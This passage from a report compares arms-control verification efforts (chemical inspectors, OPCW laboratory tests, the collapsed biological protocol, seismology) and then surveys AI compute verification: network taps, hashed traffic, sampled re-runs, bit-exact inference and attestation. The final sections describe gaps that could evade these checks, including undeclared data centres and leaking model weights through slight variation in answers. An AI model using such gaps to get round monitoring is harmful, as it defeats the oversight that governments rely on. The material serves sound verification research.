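VERIFIN also taught chemists from other countries. Finland's foreign minister said at the project's 40th anniversary that it had trained more than 900 chemists from 133 countries since 1990 (Tuomioja (2013), in *Finland and Arms Control*). Most of them cannot have had long training. Between 2000 and 2010, VERIFIN filled only 86 places on its basic and advanced laboratory courses, which lasted three or four months, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *VERIFIN Training Programme on Verification of Chemical Weapons* (2011). Fewer than 86 people took these courses, because VERIFIN chose its advanced students from those who had taken the basic course.

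The ministry spent about €450,000 a year from its aid budget on the whole training programme. Classes usually had four students, and in 2010 a place on the basic course cost about €22,000, including administration. The ministry's outside evaluators thought the teaching was very good but had doubts about the programme's design. VERIFIN had to cancel the advanced course in 2008 and 2009 because too few qualified people applied. Many of the trainees' countries were more worried about hazardous chemicals in the environment than about chemical weapons. The evaluators advised Finland to build up institutions instead of training individuals, and to do most of the teaching in developing countries. They also thought the international inspectorate should pay for courses that directly served the treaty.

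### The first chemical inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997, according to SIPRI (1997). It bans chemical weapons and requires their owners to destroy them. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Acronym Institute reported that the OPCW expected to spend $50 million in 1997.

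Inspections had to start within weeks of the Chemical Weapons Convention's entry into force, so a preparatory commission recruited trainees in advance. The OPCW's *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004) reports that the first 148 candidates began a 20-week course in January 1997. Only a few had any experience with chemical weapons or their production, so the organisation relied on states that had this experience or ran programmes to protect their troops from chemical attack. Much of the training took place in 14 countries, including China, India, Russia and the United Kingdom.

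The recruits already knew a good deal about industry or munitions. The OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997) sets out the requirements and pay for its second group. Chemical plant specialists needed at least six years of hands-on work, or ten for senior posts, not counting years in sales or management. Munitions specialists needed six years' practical experience and had to have handled chemical agents. Trainees received 75 percent of the basic salary, or about $2,500 to $3,000 a month, plus a daily allowance. A 20-week course was enough because it added knowledge of chemical weapons and inspection rules to the experience they already had.

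Training people before the treaty took effect was politically risky because the OPCW appointed only citizens of countries that had ratified it, and 25 of the first trainees came from countries that had not yet done so. In May 1997 the OPCW appointed 110 inspectors and four assistants and kept another seven trainees on probation. By the following January, 126 graduates of the course were serving, so at least five of the 25 must have joined after their governments ratified.

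At the opening of its second course, the OPCW (1998) reported that those 126 people had carried out 134 inspections in 22 countries. It had received up to 1,500 applications for the second course and accepted 79 people. It planned to reach 211 inspectors.

By 2004 the OPCW had to replace staff who were leaving, partly because of a new tenure policy. It had no extra money for training and cut the course to seven weeks. Twenty recruits went straight onto three-year contracts, and serving staff taught them on top of their normal work. Preparing the lessons alone took 570 working days. All the recruits passed their written and practical tests, though this is less impressive because the OPCW had already hired them. The OPCW postponed detailed training on two difficult jobs, investigating alleged chemical attacks and carrying out challenge inspections (which one state demands of another). It could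 manage with a seven-week course because new inspectors could now go out with experienced ones, who had not existed in 1997.

### How a proficiency test works

When inspectors' samples need laboratory analysis, the OPCW sends them only to laboratories it has designated, because a finding that a country has used nerve gas could have grave consequences. To earn and keep this status, a laboratory must hold outside accreditation and pass proficiency tests, which the OPCW has run about twice a year since 1997.

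The OPCW chooses two experienced laboratories to help with each test, one to prepare the samples and the other to mark the results. For the test that began in October 2025, a South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one marked the results, according to the OPCW (2026).

The preparing laboratory usually makes up three samples, such as soil, water and an extract from a wiped surface. It adds between four and nine chemicals related to chemical weapons, including substances that form when agents break down. It may also add contaminants to make the work harder. *OPCW Proficiency Test* (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes a test in 2000 in which the soil contained a lot of fuel oil and polyethylene glycols obscured the chemicals in the water. Each sample comes with a blank, which is the same soil or water without the added chemicals. An analyst who finds a substance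 in both knows it was part of the background.

Participants have 15 days to analyse the samples and report which relevant chemicals are present, but they don't have to report how much of each. They must confirm each identification with at least two different techniques and include the supporting measurements. The OPCW then replaces the laboratories' names with codes before the marking laboratory sees their reports, following its own rules (OPCW, 1998). The participants discuss the provisional marks at a meeting and have two weeks to comment.

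| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
| A | Identified every added chemical, with sufficient evidence |
| B | Missed one |
| C | Missed more than one, but identified more than it missed |
| D | Identified fewer than half |
| F | Reported a relevant chemical that was not there |
| F* | Did not report on time |

A single false positive earns an F regardless of how many other answers are correct (OPCW, 2025), because a false positive in a real case could lead to a false accusation. Missing a chemical lowers the score but does not automatically mean failure.

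Laboratories must support each chemical they identify with sufficient data. In the test that began in October 2025, a Hungarian army laboratory reported all seven added chemicals but did not supply sufficient data for any of them, and received a D. Of the 25 laboratories taking the test for a grade, 12 received an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D. In the harder test a year earlier, 16 of the 23 laboratories that submitted reports missed the same chemical. Designated laboratories in Germany and Spain were among the 16.

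### How a laboratory loses its status

A designated laboratory must normally take a test every calendar year, and its last three results must be three As, or two As and a B. In practice, it may miss no more than one chemical in three tests, according to *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* by Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024), who heads Türkiye's designated laboratory. If it does worse, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation. Either way, the OPCW stops sending it real samples. After an error, a laboratory must also explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it may take another test.

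The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, four of them suspended. It does not name the suspended laboratories, but it gives every laboratory's grades, and exactly four laboratories, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, fall short of the required grades. The Polish laboratory received two As and then a C in 2025. It identified all seven chemicals in the next test but received no grade because it was a trial participant. A C stays among a laboratory's last three results until it has taken three more graded tests, so recovery takes about a year and a half even with two tests a year.

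The rules are stricter for blood, urine and other biomedical samples. A laboratory must pass two consecutive annual tests to qualify and loses its status if it fails any later one, according to Defence Connect's *DST pursues technology to eliminate chemical weapons*.

The network has grown slowly under these rules, from 13 designated laboratories in August 2000 (OPCW, *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Samples*, 2000) to 22 in July 2019 (OPCW, 2019) and 30 five years later (OPCW, 2024). Established laboratories can help newcomers and exchange staff with them, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

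The tests also give rivals a reason to trust one another's chemists. China, Iran, Russia and the United States all have designated laboratories, and laboratories in all four received an A in the latest test. A government that doubts another country's analysts can look up how they did on samples whose contents they did not know. However, the OPCW does not disclose which laboratory analysed the samples in a particular investigation.

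### Practising on warheads

Warhead inspectors would have to confirm that an object is a nuclear weapon without learning how it works. The weapon's owner wants to keep the design secret, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other states build one. So the Los Alamos method of training people on the real object does not work for inspectors from most countries.

The United Kingdom and Norway began looking for a way round this in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles. Norwegians played hosts from an imaginary nuclear power that was dismantling a bomb, and British specialists played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium, so the exercise put no secrets at risk. The two countries also worked together on an information barrier, a device that measures an object's radiation but shows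 the inspector only whether it passed or failed. Both sides have to trust the device, since it could leak the host's secrets or be rigged to deceive the inspector.

In the role swap, Norwegians refused access to British weapons specialists, so each side practised the other's role. Sweden and the United States later joined Britain and Norway in a partnership that held a larger exercise at a British air base in 2017. These exercises served as training and research for small teams of government experts. No treaty has yet required inspectors to confirm that an object is a warhead, so there is no warhead inspectorate for these experts to join.

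The United States has also paid universities to train people for this work. In 2014 the National Nuclear Security Administration gave a group of universities led by Michigan $25 million over five years for research on verification technology, and in 2019 it gave a successor group, also led by Michigan, the same amount over five years. Students work on detectors and data analysis and spend time at the national laboratories, which are their most likely employers. A dozen or more universities shared $5 million a year, so the average share was at most about $400,000, enough for a professor's group with a few students. The grants' main advantage was that they lasted five years, about as long as an American doctorate takes.

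### Rehearsing a test-ban inspection

With the test-ban treaty still not in force, the CTBTO has no permanent corps of inspectors. It trains volunteers and holds exercises. The largest exercise up to that time ran for five weeks in November and December 2014 near the Dead Sea in Jordan (Oleson 2015, *On-site inspections*). More than 200 people took part, including dozens of inspectors as well as evaluators and observers, with 150 tons of laboratories and equipment.

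The organisers spent several years on the scenario. They worked out what signals a real nuclear test would produce at the monitoring stations, then created matching conditions on the ground. The inspectors had to find the site of the imaginary explosion within 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty allows for an inspection. They searched from the air and on foot, took environmental samples, listened for small tremors, and mapped the area's magnetic and gravity fields.

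The exercise tested the whole operation more than the individuals in it. Gordon MacLeod, who managed the project, said the main aim was to learn what needed fixing. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said afterwards that the organisation had raised its inspection capability to the same high level as its monitoring network. That comparison was generous, because by 2014 the network had detected three North Korean nuclear tests, while the inspectors had searched only for fictional explosions in scenarios written by their colleagues.

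### Money, people and time

The OPCW built its inspectorate fastest. It had a treaty with a date by which inspections had to begin, a budget for salaries, and a supply of experienced chemists and munitions experts who needed only months of extra training. The test-ban treaty has also been signed, but it has no date for entry into force, so its inspectors are still volunteers. The times below start from different kinds of decision, so they are only roughly comparable.

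| Effort | Money | People or laboratories | From decision to working capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA measurement training | US support programme: more than $20 million in its first five years, $12 million in 2016 | Over 1,000 inspectors trained at Los Alamos | 7 years, from the first course (1973) to compulsory training (1980) |
| VERIFIN training | About €450,000 a year | More than 900 chemists by 2013 | 17 years, from the research project (1973) to the first courses (1990) |
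| OPCW inspectors | About $50 million for the whole organisation in 1997 | 126 by January 1998 | About 4½ years, from signature to the first inspections, including 20 weeks of training |
| OPCW designated laboratories | Mostly paid for by their own governments | 13 in 2000, 29 in 2026 | About 2 years, from the rules (May 1997) to a network of at least 12 (June 1999) |
| Warhead verification | $25 million for each five-year university grant | Small government teams and university groups | 2 years to a first joint exercise (2009), but no inspectorate |
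| Test-ban on-site inspection | Part of the CTBTO's budget | More than 200 in the 2014 exercise | 18 years, from signature to the 2014 exercise, and still no right to inspect |

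## Where did verification communities fail to form, or shrink after they were built?

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, 21 years before the chemical treaty, but the biological treaty still has no inspectors. They spent most of the 1990s trying to agree on a system of checks and gave up in 2001. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together on arms control in the mid-1990s and had stopped by the end of the decade. American seismologists lost about three-quarters of their main military research budget between 1970 and 1979. If these cases had capable scientists and willing partners, as the successes did, those were not enough to build or sustain a verification community.

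### VEREX

The Biological Weapons Convention lets laboratories work with dangerous microbes for medicine and defence, so whether a laboratory is breaking it depends largely on the purpose of the work. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, writes that the United States blocked negotiations on verification in 1991, arguing that no international system could verify the ban, and agreed only to a study by government experts. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation to the talks that followed.

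The study group, known as VEREX, held four two-week sessions in Geneva in 1992 and 1993. Delegations proposed 21 measures. Some could be carried out from a distance, such as satellite surveillance, reading scientific publications and requiring states to declare their facilities. Others needed access to a site, such as interviewing staff, auditing records, taking samples and leaving monitoring instruments in place. The experts judged each measure by six sets of criteria, including whether it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what staff and equipment it would need, and whether it would expose trade secrets. They also examined five combinations of measures to see whether they revealed more together than separately.

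VEREX (1993) concluded that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying, but that some measures would strengthen the convention. Many measures would first require agreed lists of agents, which the experts found difficult to draw up.

Ward calls these results vague and inconclusive. The group worked by consensus, which encourages cautious wording, and relied mostly on papers. Its summary does not estimate how often any measure would miss a violation or raise a false alarm. The delegates did discuss two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three countries reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. This was useful evidence about secrecy, but it did not show whether inspectors would have recognised a weapons programme.

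### Why the biological protocol collapsed

In 1995, governments began negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition to the convention. The negotiating mandate, quoted in Dando and Whitby (2025), called for reliable, cost-effective and minimally intrusive measures that covered all relevant facilities. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. Under the compromise, states would declare certain facilities, accept visits to a random selection of them and allow investigations of suspected violations.

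On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said no changes could make it acceptable. The United States also refused to endorse further negotiations, as Whitehair and Brugger reported, and the talks ended that summer.

Mahley's main argument was scientific. In his speech, published by the US government's information service as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (USINFO, 2001), he said that relatively few plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, which are toxic and corrosive enough to require recognisable equipment. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, possibly tens of thousands. Ward adds that a single room could hold enough equipment for a devastating attack, and that a country could grow the agent within days of deciding to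 use it, leaving no stockpile to find.

Random visits could achieve little under these conditions. Suppose a hypothetical country has 10,000 relevant facilities and declares 500 of them, and inspectors visit 25 of those a year. A secret programme at a facility chosen at random from all 10,000 would have a 0.25 percent chance of a visit each year. If the government put the programme in an undeclared facility, it would face no random visits at all. But supporters of the protocol thought that declarations, visits and investigations together would make a government less sure that it could keep a violation hidden.

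Industry secrecy is another possible explanation. During the talks, the Federation of American Scientists and the drug industry's trade association set out their disagreements in a joint paper, FAS and PhRMA. The scientists considered routine visits essential, but the industry thought the risk to its secrets and reputation outweighed the visits' value. Mahley similarly said that a plant's capacity could reveal the size of its market and that its layout could reveal how it produced more cheaply than its rivals.

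The trial inspections suggest that companies could have managed this risk, although two visits arranged by willing governments are weak evidence. After the collapse, CSIS, a Washington think tank, recruited more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan further trials. Some people in the industry evidently thought that inspections could be done without exposing trade secrets.

Ward blames politics for the failure of the talks. Russia, which Western governments suspected of continuing the Soviet weapons programme, wanted the protocol to define permitted quantities of each agent. VEREX had also wanted agreed lists, but Ward thought the Russian version would give weapons work legal cover, because a small permitted culture can quickly become a large one. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to weaken Western controls on exports of biological equipment. Russia and China opposed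 investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, which are among the few signs of a violation that outsiders might notice. American officials disagreed among themselves about whether to copy the chemical treaty. Ward argues that the talks would have failed even without Mahley's speech, because every state had a veto.

This account conveniently spreads the blame beyond Ward's own government. Earlier that week, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had supported using Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision. This support did not commit their governments to signing it, and in May a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan had asked to return to the older draft. But the Arms Control Association had argued before the rejection that the compromise was generous to the United States on every point it considered critical.

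The best evidence that politics was decisive is a change in American policy. According to Ward, the Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verifying the ban but thought that a weaker protocol could still deter violations. The George W. Bush administration also knew that biology was hard to inspect, but it didn't think an imperfect system was worth having. Better science might have narrowed that disagreement, as it did for underground tests, but nobody had funded research on biological verification at anything close to Vela Uniform's level.

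The negotiating group still exists, but only formally. In October 2025, 24 years after the talks collapsed, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) listed compliance and verification among seven areas for strengthening the convention.

### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

American and Chinese weapons scientists worked together in the 1990s. In July 1994 the US State Department asked the Energy Department, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, to arrange exchanges with their Chinese counterparts. The main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Each side contributed its own people and equipment, and no American money went to China, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998). Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia, one of the three American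 laboratories involved.

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, had wanted to start with basic science because he thought shared research was the best way to build trust. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Hecker (2026) complains in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that these controls made Los Alamos lose the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

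The programme still produced five major workshops in its first two years and a joint demonstration near Beijing in June 1998. The Chinese supplied a vault-like room, real nuclear material and the instruments to measure it. The Americans supplied security sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and software to track the material. Scientists from the two countries also compared computer models for tracing airborne radioactive material to its source, a technique that test-ban monitors need.

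The Americans and Chinese made less progress on seismology. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of mining blasts in both countries, so that analysts could learn to recognise them in test-ban data. The Chinese weapons academy said the work was outside its remit. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the recordings might help outsiders calculate the yields of past explosions.

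This fear was reasonable, because the data that a verifier needs for calibration can also be intelligence about the country that provides it. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, had visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nor in 1982 and brought home pieces of rock for the laboratory to analyse. AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, reports that information from such visits about the tunnels' geology and depth later improved American estimates of the yields of Chinese tests.

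The exchanges ended because of an American spying scandal. In 1998 a House committee under Christopher Cox began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, and then widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. Its report, completed in January 1999, alleged that visits by Chinese scientists made it easier for China to target American weapons designers. After the press reported the allegations, American officials discouraged contact, and China broke off relations with the laboratories for several years.

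Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, replied that the laboratories had recognised the risk of spying from the start and taken steps to control it, which the Cox report did not discuss. The passages Di Capua quotes describe opportunities for spying but do not identify any secret that leaked through the exchanges. Di Capua worked at the Livermore laboratory, which had taken part in the programme that the paper defends. But an official review under Admiral David Jeremiah, which found that China had obtained American warhead secrets by espionage, also pointed to the potential value of scientific contacts, according to Hecker.

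Starting in 2004, Hecker and Chinese colleagues tried to revive the programme. A Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, insisted on a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the American nuclear security agency could get his government to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial". The wording mattered personally to the Chinese scientists because the Cox report had led many people in China to believe that the scientists had stolen their achievements.

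Civilian cooperation did recover. *Technical Cooperation in U.S.-China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) describes a second joint demonstration in 2005, security improvements before the Beijing Olympics and a 2011 agreement to set up a nuclear security centre in Beijing. But the two sides lost the direct link between their weapons laboratories, along with plans to simulate test-ban inspections and analyse monitoring data together. Hecker does not know how many of the civilian security improvements reached China's weapons complex. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries to explore how they might check AI commitments.

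### Seismology after 1970

ARPA, the Pentagon agency behind Vela Uniform, reduced its spending on American test-ban seismology, although the field had no comparable scandal. The National Research Council gives ARPA's annual budget for seismic research and array development, excluding the Air Force's own monitoring operations. The conversion to 1970 prices below uses US consumer prices.

| Year | Budget | In 1970 prices | Test-ban diplomacy at the time |
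|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $31 million | $31 million | No limit on underground yields |
| 1974 | $10 million | about $8 million | 150-kiloton limit signed |
| 1979 | $8 million | about $4 million | Talks on a complete ban under way |
| 1982 | $18 million | about $7 million | Those talks had ended |
| 1987 | $16 million | about $5.5 million | American seismologists had begun recording in Kazakhstan |

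The budget fell by 74 percent between 1970 and 1979, or about 86 percent after inflation. It was lowest while diplomats were negotiating a complete ban, and it rose again after they stopped. At its later peak, in 1982 and 1983, it had less than a quarter of its 1970 purchasing power.

Universities were partly protected at first. They received about $6 million a year from ARPA, which was about a fifth of the budget in 1970 and, if the amount held steady, three-quarters of it in 1979. Inflation still reduced the money's buying power by almost half over the decade.

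After 1983 ARPA put a growing share of its money into new arrays and a computer centre near Washington. By the early 1990s most of the remaining budget was going into communications, automatic processing and software for what became the prototype of the test-ban treaty's data centre. The treaty's network depended on this work. But university research declined considerably on questions that faster computers could not answer, such as how seismic waves travel through a region nobody had studied.

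In 1990 Congress took some of ARPA's money to create an Air Force programme for university research, which ran from 1991 to 1996 and awarded $3.3 million a year from 1993. The programme supported useful studies of seismic waves in Eurasia, Africa and elsewhere, but its budget was in trouble every year and many leading seismologists stayed away. Its funding was a poor basis for hiring doctoral students because it might disappear after 12 months.

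Outside research as a whole also depended on several sponsors. In 1995 an Air Force laboratory managed $11.3 million for it from seven budgets, and about a third of that money came from the Energy Department. The Energy Department then cut its support from about $4.4 million in 1996 to $0.4 million in 1997. Total funding for outside research fell from about $12 million to roughly $9 million in the fiscal year that began a week after the test-ban treaty opened for signature.

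The National Research Council warned in 1997 that such swings would drive the best researchers into other fields. It recommended commitments lasting several years and a "firewall" to protect basic research funding from the urgent costs of building the data centre. It also wanted a copy of the monitoring system on which outside scientists could test new methods with real signals. The scientists on its panel had an interest in asking for more research money, but the seismologists who had avoided the Air Force programme made their warning somewhat more credible.

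Monitoring research as a whole was much better funded than the universities' share suggests. The Energy Department's test-ban programme had $69.6 million in 1997, of which $45.1 million went to satellite systems and $11.6 million to seismic methods. The National Academies' 2021 figure of over $500 million a year for one office of the US nuclear security agency covers far more than seismology, so we can't tell from it whether university seismologists ever regained their lost funding.

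### What the failures have in common

A handful of people could stop or cut back any of these three efforts. One government's refusal ended the biological talks, a political scandal in one country ended the laboratory exchanges, and one agency's change of priorities shrank a research field. The Group of Scientific Experts outlasted long gaps in the test-ban negotiations, partly because dozens of countries took part. The biological talks also had many participants, more than 50 states, but they needed consensus. Having many participants seems to help only when the rest can carry on after one leaves, as seismologists exchanging data could.

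Fear of exposure also played a part in biology and the laboratory exchanges. Drug companies worried about revealing their production methods, Chinese testers about revealing their yields, and American politicians about revealing warhead designs. This fear does not explain the cuts to seismology, because the sponsor was funding research on other countries' explosions.

Three cases are too few to support a general rule, especially since all of them depended on American decisions between 1970 and 2001. They were also chosen because they went badly, so they cannot show how many programmes with a single sponsor survived. The lesson about steady funding also has an exception, because governments agreed on a test-ban treaty and built its network while American university research was shrinking. That network could draw on seismologists and methods that Vela Uniform had funded decades earlier, which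 biological inspectors would not have had.

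## What would AI verification measure, and how well do its tools work?

The United States argued against the biological protocol on the grounds that permitted and forbidden work used the same equipment, in thousands of places. AI verifiers also face the equipment problem, because the same chips can train a new AI model or run a finished one to answer users' requests (inference). The number of places is less of a problem. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing power can be counted, and that only a small number of companies have enough of it for the most advanced work.

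Most proposals therefore start with computing. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo Design, an engineering firm that tests hardware for verification, gives a typical claim a government might want to prove: certain chips are only running finished models, not training new ones.

### Recording everything and re-running a sample

The leading design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft, covers the design from end to end. Cankaya assumes that two rival states both have first-rate hackers, that neither trusts chips the other supplies, and that each would cheat only if it expected to get away with it.

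The prover first isolates a group of AI chips so that data can enter or leave only through known cables. The verifier attaches a device called a network tap to those cables. The tap copies the traffic, divides it into segments and computes a hash of each segment, a short string of digits that identifies it. Anyone who has the segment can recompute its hash, but nobody can recover the segment from its hash. The verifier receives only the hashes. The prover keeps the traffic, which contains trade secrets and users' messages, and declares which job each part came from.

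Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks the prover for the data behind them. The data go into a small sealed cluster of computers in the prover's building. Cankaya wants the cluster to have at least three sets of machines: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each set checks the data against the hash, re-runs the declared job and compares the result with the recorded one. Software then checks whether the job complied with the agreement, for example whether the model was on an approved list. If the results from all the machines match, the cluster sends out a short verdict, normally little more than a list of the hashes that passed.

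A prover who cannot produce matching data has failed the check. A re-run that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

Both sides can watch what the devices send with optical splitters, pieces of fused glass fibre that copy a light signal without electronics. Cankaya relies on glass because nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The British and Norwegian information barrier for warheads was an attempt to solve the same problem.

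Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed the tap in detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), but had not built one when they published in June. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to tap and record its network. The arrangement that would let two hostile parties rely on the same device is still untested. The designers think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

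A network tap's location determines what it records. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap at one level of a data centre's network can miss traffic at the levels below. Taps on the outer links would not record a job that stayed inside the building, although they would make it hard to get the results out.

Some information could still leak through a model's answers, which vary slightly for reasons that a verifier cannot fully check. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this variation could hide about 0.1 bit per token (a token is a word or part of one). In a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and that the prover controls every answer, but the leak is far larger than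 any other they found.

### The arithmetic of sampling

Re-running every job would take about as much computing as the original work, so verifiers would check a sample. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the recorded segments is misdeclared and the verifier checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest segment. The chance that all *n* checks do so is (1 − *f*)^*n*, and the chance of catching at least one misdeclared segment is

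*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 percent of segments are misdeclared, a verifier who checks 300 segments has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one misdeclared segment, because the probability of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

| Checks | Chance of detection if 1% is misdeclared | Chance of detection if 0.1% is misdeclared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
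| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the total number of segments, so a data centre that handles billions of requests needs no more checks than one that handles a million. Computers could make thousands of these checks a day, whereas in 1963 the American and Soviet governments argued over whether to allow three inspections or seven, because each one meant sending a team across Soviet territory.

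When random checks find no misdeclared work, they limit the share that could be misdeclared, but even a small share can be a large amount. Cankaya's system overview gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. If 11,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests were misdeclared. That still allows nearly five million misdeclared requests a day, which is too little computing to help much with training a large model but enough for someone to ask a great many questions about making a nerve agent.

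The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a misdeclared segment. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of catching a 1 percent violation, instead of 95 percent. Checks can also produce false alarms. If one honest segment in 1,000 fails its check because of a fault, 3,000 checks will produce about three false alarms, and the verifier will have the same difficulty as a seismologist with too many suspicious earthquakes. One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that frequent false alarms would lead verifiers to dismiss real violations, and that the draft had no procedure for telling false alarms from violations. Cankaya concedes in the draft that the two governments would need to agree on one in advance.

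Sampling cannot detect computing that nobody recorded, because the fraction *f* refers only to recorded segments. If a government runs a forbidden job in an undeclared data centre, every recorded segment can be accurate. Then *f* is zero, and so is the chance of detection, however many checks the verifier makes. The same is true of a job that runs in a monitored building without crossing a tap. Verifiers need other methods to find these jobs.

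### Getting the same answer twice

Comparing a re-run with the original is hard because computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests they are handling at once. In one test, 1,000 runs of the same request through a large Qwen model, with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different answers.

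Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a check that tolerates rounding. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software then usually adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier starts from the same seed, it generates the same random numbers, so an honest provider's choices should differ from the verifier's only because of rounding. When the recorded token *c* differs from the verifier's choice *v*, the verifier computes

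*δ* = (*s*ᵥ + *T g*ᵥ) − (*s*꜀ + *T g*꜀)

where *s* is the verifier's score for a token, *g* is the random number and *T* sets how much randomness counts. A near-tie gives a *δ* close to zero, and a token that the declared model would hardly ever have chosen gives a large one. The verifier averages *δ* over many tokens and compares the result with the range from honest runs.

More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the check almost perfectly separated honest runs from runs of a cheaper version of the model, with its numbers compressed to four bits each. The check requires nothing extra from the provider, because the answer itself is the evidence. It worked less well when honest providers used two types of chip. For one Qwen model, the extra variation made it hard to spot a small change in the randomness setting.

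An exact match would leave less room for doubt. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models on NVIDIA chips with ordinary software. When the type of chip, the software and the number of simultaneous requests were fixed, repeated runs agreed to the last bit, except for some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Earlier researchers had removed the variation with special software that slowed the chips by about 20 percent. Cankaya's method needs only a record of the conditions, and only the number of simultaneous requests changes from step to step.

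Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so a verifier would not need the same chips. In a test on one part of a small model, Qwen3-4B, all 71 million intermediate values matched. Checking 3,200 requests a day on a model 25 times as large would take about three server processors before counting the extra work of imitation, and at least 30 after. By the sampling formula, those checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching misdeclaration of 0.1 percent. The processors would cost very little compared with a large data centre. The experiments covered only inference on NVIDIA chips.

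Training is harder to check because every step changes the model that the next step starts from. The prover has to save the model's state at intervals so that a verifier can load one saved state, repeat the next stretch of training with the same data and compare the results. Researchers have tried this mainly for customers who pay a company to adapt an existing model, a much smaller job than training a leading model from scratch. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that records hashes as training proceeds and lets the customer choose which layers and steps to repeat inside protected hardware. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses sealed measurements from each step to guide a random choice of intervals. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact repetition is hard to deploy in training software tuned for speed, so its method compares the corrections made to the model at each step and allows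 for legitimate differences between chips.

Cryptographers have another approach, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. It could eventually replace the sealed cluster. For a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, a proof of one pass through the model took 803 seconds on one chip. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, based on a separate pass for every token. In an overview, Cankaya instead counts a single pass over the finished text, which would take about 13 minutes to prove. On that basis, 100 chips could supply the 11,000 daily checks in the sampling example. The leading models are much larger, and Cankaya expects a proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times the size.

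### Signed statements from the chip

With attestation, a chip would sign a record of what it ran. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which uses the key to sign statements that anyone can check but nobody else should be able to forge. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which protected hardware computes a hash of the input and signs it together with a fresh number, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one. After the model has run, the hardware signs a second hash that ties together the input, the model and the output. Because signing takes time, the system signs once for a batch of requests, and the signing time per user falls as the batch grows.

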